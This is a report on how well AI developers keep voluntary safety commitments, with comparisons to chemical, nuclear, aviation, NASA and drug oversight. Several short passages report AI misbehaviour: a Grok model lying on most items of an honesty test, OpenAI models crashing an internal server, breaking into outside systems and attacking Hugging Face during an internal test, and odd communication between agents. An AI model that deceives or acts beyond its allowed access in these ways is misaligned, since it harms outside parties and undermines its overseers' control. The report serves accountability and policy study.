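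A single compliance score hides these differences. Suppose a company has made 20 promises. It kept eight, broke two and rewrote three, while three are untested and four cannot be verified. Its supporters can say that it kept 80 percent of the promises that anyone could judge (8 of 10), and its critics can say that it demonstrably kept only 40 percent of the total (8 of 20). Publishing all five numbers avoids an argument over which percentage to use.

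### Sixteen companies and the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of this kind. It divides the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and applies them to all 16 signatory companies. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 judgements, giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements.

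The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. Because the final answers were split almost evenly between yes and no, two people answering at random in those proportions would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 percent in one version of the study and 52 percent in the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple, which signed almost a year after most of the others, scored 13 percent.

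Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. The study's text lists the data company Palantir among the zeros, but its detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which would leave ten zeros and raise the average to 23 percent.

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024, so the scores measure public disclosure, not conduct. A company that scored zero on weight security may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised publication, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described enough of their security to score 67 percent, so a company can publish something useful without helping anyone steal its weights.

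Passing an indicator can also mean little. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies with no sound or image models passed automatically. A company could also have scored 100 percent while releasing a model that failed its safety tests, because the White House text did not make release depend on test results.

The study's main recommendation is that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. Companies could then publish a standard report, perhaps six months after signing, listing what they had done about each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions. The page is Anthropic's own account, but critics can use it to challenge particular claims.

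An earlier check showed how much the verdict depends on the standard a judge applies. In 2024, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the newsletter Transformer that Google, Microsoft and Meta had technically met their promise to pay people who reported flaws (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). But their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are among the most important flaws. Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft full marks for this commitment and Google and Meta half marks.

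Stein-Perlman also found that Meta did not seem to test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk that the White House text explicitly mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor. Meta's reply is a reasonable argument that it was managing the danger, but it doesn't show that Meta ran the test it had promised.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

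The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then across the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
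|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute used news reports and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Their answers included facts they had not volunteered elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". But the institute could not verify what the companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were true.

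Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or had very different opinions that averaged to one.

The finding on weakened commitments is stronger, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger limit. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

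The institute also campaigns. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments (Future of Life Institute, *Statement*, 2026). It now wants a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

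One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Neither measures how safely a company behaves, but they probably make little difference to the overall grade. Both belong to an area with ten indicators, so a reviewer who weighted all ten equally would give each a sixtieth of the grade (1/10 × 1/6).

The reviewers' general outlook probably matters more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of them, Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the revised policies, which still require safeguards in many circumstances.

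Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework.

The index is most useful for its published evidence, which readers can judge whatever they think of the institute's politics. That evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, the release of Astra and the pauses in training. On December 2, the Future of Life Institute still listed the July edition as its latest.

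### Lapses and the companies' explanations

Two companies in the index, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), appear to have broken a promise outright. Both were among the original Seoul signatories, all of which agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, the institute found that neither had done so. Checking whether a company has published a framework takes no technical knowledge, but this case has attracted much less attention than disputes over companies that did publish one.

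xAI came closer. In February 2025, it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and it followed this with a fuller version in August. Gallagher counts the framework as six months late and reports no explanation for the delay. xAI could argue that the draft met the deadline, but a document without its main contents can't do what the Seoul commitment required, which was to show how the company would manage severe risks.

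xAI's August framework set an unusually clear rule that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it works as an agent, as coding models often do. Unless the framework exempted coding models, xAI broke its rule, and it should have written any exemption into the framework before the release.

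xAI had also launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, which it published the following month. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said at the time that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He may well have been right, but outsiders could not examine the results when the model became available.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that none was needed because it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many tests. The White House text that OpenAI had signed covered only models beyond the industry's current best, so OpenAI probably did not break that promise, although it departed from its usual practice.

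A system card would still have been useful, because a less capable model can have weaker safeguards. When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, below both o3 and GPT-4o-mini. It did much better on jailbreaks written by people, scoring 0.96.

Three cases from 2026 are harder to settle. In one, OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

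In another case, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on February 12. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that Google first said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and then said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been using the new model.

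Google may have run every required test without publishing them all, since its framework doesn't require it to publish each one immediately. Without the test records or confirmation of which model was running, outsiders can't verify whether it did.

The last case, Altman's promise to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, shows why a checker should split a promise into parts. OpenAI did bring in outside evaluators, but by Transluce's account it has not yet given them that level of access. Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep that part of the promise.

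### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic met its goal of outperforming its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks, and this is one of the best-documented successes. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's measurements, but they can check the deadline, the standard and the published comparisons.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also kept the promise to publish a framework, which Mistral and Z.ai broke. Critics dislike the contents of these published frameworks. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly documented red-teaming for every type of risk in the White House text.

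OpenAI kept a narrower promise in 2025 by launching parental controls for ChatGPT, but it was under pressure from the Raine lawsuit and heavy publicity. Keeping the promise under those conditions is weaker evidence of how the company will act without outside scrutiny.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, question by question

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how careful judges can reach different verdicts from the same text and evidence. The campaign group PauseAI made the case against Google in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

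On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use the model free of charge but published no safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke Google's promises to the White House and in Seoul. A Google executive said the company considered the release "experimental". On April 16, Google published a six-page model card that did not mention outside testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". On April 28, Google added a reference to outside testers without naming them.

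That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the public release.

The Seoul text commits companies to assessing a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and explaining how, if at all, outsiders such as governments are involved. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments.

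| Question | Evidence | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Google assess the risks before release? | Google says it tested the model internally | Impossible to verify | Kept |
| Did it publish its assessment in time? | Model card after 22 days | Broken | Kept, because the text sets no deadline |
| Did it explain the role of governments? | It did not answer Fortune's questions in April; it named the UK institute in August | Broken | Kept late |

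The two judges disagree partly about what "deploy" means. If an experimental release is not a deployment, Google's duties had not yet begun on March 25. This defence is weak because the public could use the model, and any danger from misuse would have been the same whatever Google called the release. The lawmakers sensibly asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.

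Timing is harder to judge. A strict judge will say that Google defeated the purpose of the promise, because a report published three weeks after a release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day. A lenient judge will answer that the governments could have set a deadline and did not. PauseAI implicitly accepts part of the lenient argument, since it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks.

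It makes a stronger claim about the commitment to explain the role of governments, which it says Google "explicitly violated". That seems right to me, because Google was asked directly about this model and gave no answer for months. A defender could reply that the text only calls for an explanation of how outsiders are generally involved, not a list for each model. On the first question, "impossible to verify" is fairer than "broken", because Google may have tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

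### Which promises last

Companies have kept promises most reliably when the result was visible and easy to produce. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Companies have been slower to publish safety reports, which take staff time during a launch and may contain bad news.

Promises to give up revenue or scarce resources have lasted less well. Four leading developers weakened their pause pledges, and OpenAI reportedly never gave its safety researchers the computing power it had promised them. The delay of Astra is the main exception, because OpenAI held back some valuable work under a rule it had written more than a year earlier.

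Outsiders notice some lapses much more easily than others. Anyone can see within minutes that a system card is missing, but outsiders may never learn that a company skipped an internal test. Companies that publish detailed rules also give critics more to check, and a scorecard that counted only breaches would give a perfect record to a company that had made no commitments.

Precise wording helps, but a commitment also has to make clear which models it covers. xAI's honesty rule named a test and set a numerical limit, so nobody had to argue about whether 71.9 percent was too high. Instead, xAI argued that the rule didn't cover the model. Google made a similar argument about a release it called "experimental", and OpenAI about a model it said was not "frontier". Drafters could prevent many of these disputes by making a promise apply to every model the company releases, with any exceptions listed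 in advance.

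## What other high-hazard industries show

AI developers have made formal release commitments only since 2023, which is too short to show which kinds last. Chemical companies, nuclear operators, aircraft makers, drug companies and NASA have decades of experience with similar promises and controls, and researchers and official inquiries have studied how well these worked.

### Voluntary codes in the chemical industry

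In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to follow.

King and Lenox (2000) explained in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the code listed more than 100 management practices but required no particular results. Each company set its own targets and could meet the rule on reducing waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Companies also assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. AI safety frameworks are similar in that each developer sets its own thresholds and usually decides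 for itself whether it has met them.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Members improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, so membership was a poor guide to which companies were clean.

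Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the code would look worse than it was if the companies that joined were those that found it hardest to cut pollution. Their 2013 paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, corrected for this and still found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

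The same two researchers found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They estimated that the code reduced accidents by 69 percent, although another method gave an effect less than a quarter as large. The code may have worked better for safety than for pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A code that spreads good practice can help companies do what is already in their interest, but it may not make them pay to protect other people. A voluntary AI code might therefore do more to prevent the theft of model weights, which a developer wants to prevent anyway, than to prevent misuse that harms strangers.

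The association introduced peer review in 1996 to strengthen the code. When campaigners contacted plants two years later, only 25 percent were willing and able to share information that the code required them to share, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). From 2005, members also needed outside certification of their management systems. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents, both in the 2014 paper and in the published version.

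One likely reason is that the certifiers examined management practices, and a company can have good management practices without reducing its emissions. Anthropic's yearly third-party review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, has the same weakness.

The chemical industry still cites its progress as evidence that the code works. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers* lists a 22 percent fall in more serious process safety events since 2017. But without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the code. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period that King and Lenox studied, so members could have pointed to a large improvement even though they did no better than other companies. An AI developer that reports fewer jailbreaks than last year should likewise show how its rivals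 did.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The most detailed public account of how INPO works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered it a useful model for oil companies.

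As of 2010, INPO inspected each plant every two years. A team of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the plant and three or four more preparing and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and studied maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. The public never saw the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

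The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged lower premiums to plants with the best ones. It required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, so a utility that left INPO would probably have risked losing its insurance.

Even so, peer pressure could be slow. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were sleeping on the job. The utility's leaders did not lose their posts until 1988, after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down.

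Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judged this form of self-regulation a surprising success, in large part because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, add that regulation limited competition between utilities, so a careful operator had less to fear from a careless competitor. They also say that the NRC was ready to punish companies that ignored INPO.

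The evidence that INPO improved safety is weaker than its reputation suggests. Claims Journal (2010) reported that American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. Running time measures reliability, which is related to safety but not the same thing. Nearly every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no comparison group like the one King and Lenox used, and the government also tightened its own rules in the same period.

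INPO and the NRC also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through almost the entire thickness of the reactor's steel lid. A congressional watchdog later urged the NRC to act more aggressively on the issues behind the plant's shutdown. INPO remains part of the American system and contributed to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

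Frontier AI has few enough leading developers that their chief executives could meet and hear each other's safety grades. They would not need to agree on launch dates, so the meeting should raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint slowdown. The inspectors would need substantial funding. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had a 2010 budget of $99 million for 104 reactors, or about $950,000 each, and it paid industry salaries so that it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

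Consequences would be harder to arrange, because AI developers carry so little insurance that insurers have little leverage over them, and no American regulator has the NRC's power to shut them down. The National Commission warned against relying on self-policing alone. In 2004, the American financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices.

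### Who pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on auditing comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests some auditors were making the numbers up.

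Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a package of four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
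- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character.

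Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report. The regulator rarely took its toughest measures against plants slightly over the limit, but usually threatened closure or cut off the utilities when a plant exceeded it tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, though auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time, auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

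AI developers still choose most of their own assessors. A government could instead charge developers a fee and use the money to appoint assessors at random, but there are too few qualified organisations for random selection to make much difference. Repeating some of the tests would be easier. If each result had a 20 percent chance of being rechecked by a second team, an assessor who had reported ten results as less serious than they were would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>).

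Honest AI audits might still change less than honest pollution audits did in Gujarat. The regulator there could compare a pollution reading with a legal limit and act on it. An AI assessor who reports that a safeguard is weak usually has no legal standard to cite and no regulator with comparable powers to act on the report.

### Delegated approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. This arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

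Boeing had developed the plane quickly to compete with a new Airbus model, and wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed that training, according to the final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020). In a 2016 survey that the committee obtained of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure".

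Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not. An AI assessor who sees only an early version of a model could likewise miss important later changes.

The FAA had the power to ground the plane after the first crash. Its analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it restarted its hacking evaluations three days after its models had crashed an internal server.

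OpenAI's and Anthropic's model releases face less independent oversight than Boeing's aircraft did, because no regulator has to approve them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. A law could protect the people who approve AI models in the same way. They would also need to be able to report directly to someone outside the company, so that a manager could not decide what the regulator hears.

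### How NASA got used to warning signs

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the engineers studied it and concluded that the seal still had a safety margin. Each time a shuttle came back safely with more damage, the damage seemed more acceptable.

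The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When a departure from the design repeatedly causes no disaster, people come to treat it as normal. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, contrary to the common view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. This is more worrying than deliberate rule-breaking, because a company could make the same mistake and still pass an audit of its procedures.

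The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. Part of the problem was that the discussion focused on flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. All four launches with joints colder than 65°F had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. AI developers should therefore keep records of uneventful runs as well as incidents, or they may not notice which conditions make incidents more likely.

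NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia, which broke up in February 2003 after insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. The accident investigation board found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the missions for which it had images. Managers had come to see this mainly as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, managers refused, and the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

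The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for costs or schedules. It pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which separates the people who run a project from those who certify its safety. The National Commission also lists "special efforts to be vigilant against complacency" among SUBSAFE's principles.

NASA felt pressure to keep to its schedule even though it had no commercial rival about to launch a better shuttle. An agreement to slow down would therefore not be enough to stop AI developers from ignoring warning signs. OpenAI staff, for example, had noticed odd communication between AI agents two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could make every decision to tolerate such an anomaly expire after 30 days unless someone outside the team renewed it, so that staff would have to justify continuing.

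### Approval before sale in medicine

In 1960, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a fixed time. That year, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Her requests were still keeping it off the American market when doctors discovered that it caused severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

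Waiting can also lead to deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new rules cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the law was probably not the only cause.

From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepted review deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals saved up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. Hiring more reviewers therefore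 looks like a safer way to speed up decisions than setting tighter deadlines. The same is probably true of AI companies, because a fixed launch date can cut testing short.

The FDA's incentives are almost the opposite of an AI company's. The public blames the agency for approving a dangerous drug, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it exists. For an AI company, the losses from waiting are more visible than the harm from releasing too early. An AI licensing agency would probably be too slow in some cases, and its delays would be a loss if models were helping to cure diseases. Those delays would be easier to justify for the few models that might help cause a catastrophe than for every new chatbot.

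Drug companies can wait for approval more easily because patents stop rivals from copying their products, and rivals' new drugs must go through the same approval process. AI developers have no comparable protection. Trials also suit drugs better than AI models because, unlike a pill, a model can change after approval and may behave differently in a trial. Nor can a trial directly test whether people could use a model to start a pandemic.

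The FDA's control over a new drug begins long before the drug goes on sale, and this part of the system would carry over well to AI. A company must apply to the agency and normally wait 30 days before it first tests the drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The table compares the conditions that helped or weakened each arrangement with those facing frontier developers.

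| Arrangement | Do companies suffer for each other's accidents? | Is there a regulator behind it? | Can outsiders measure results? | Who can stop operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Yes, through their reputation | Not to enforce the code | Yes, from emissions reports | Nobody under the code |
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Partly | The NRC; INPO's worst grade also triggers a shutdown |
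| Gujarat's reformed audits | Little | Yes | Yes | The state regulator |
| 737 MAX approval | Little | Yes, but it delegated much of the work | Partly | The FAA, which waited |
| Drug approval | Little | Yes | Yes, in trials | The FDA |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Mostly the developer; the EU can restrict sales |

According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the FAA limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, while no AI developer had set an explicit limit on acceptable risk as of early 2025. AI has very few accident statistics, and past releases give developers little evidence about rare disasters. Even if 50 frontier models had come out without a catastrophe, the risk from each could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence (0.942<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.05). Near misses are more common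 and so more informative, which is a strong reason for developers to share reports of them.

The hazards also change with each model. The National Commission found that after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, oil companies and the government made tankers safer but did too little to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling. AI developers face this problem every few months. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and at that rate it would release 13 models between two INPO-style inspections. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Inspectors would need to be at the company continuously or return whenever it trained a much stronger model.

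AI companies lose more business through restraint than nuclear utilities did, because they compete for customers who can switch to another company's model in minutes if they tire of waiting. But AI companies share some of the damage from accidents. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, European regulators sent questions to leading developers around the world. An accident bad enough to bring strict regulation would hurt careful companies as well as careless ones, so the careful ones have a reason to support inspections of their rivals.

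Unlike an airliner still in the factory, an AI model can do harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so approval before sale would have come too late. The closer precedent is the FDA's control over drug trials. A similar rule for AI could require developers to notify a regulator 30 days before they first let a much more capable model run code or use tools, and allow the regulator to stop the test if the containment was inadequate.
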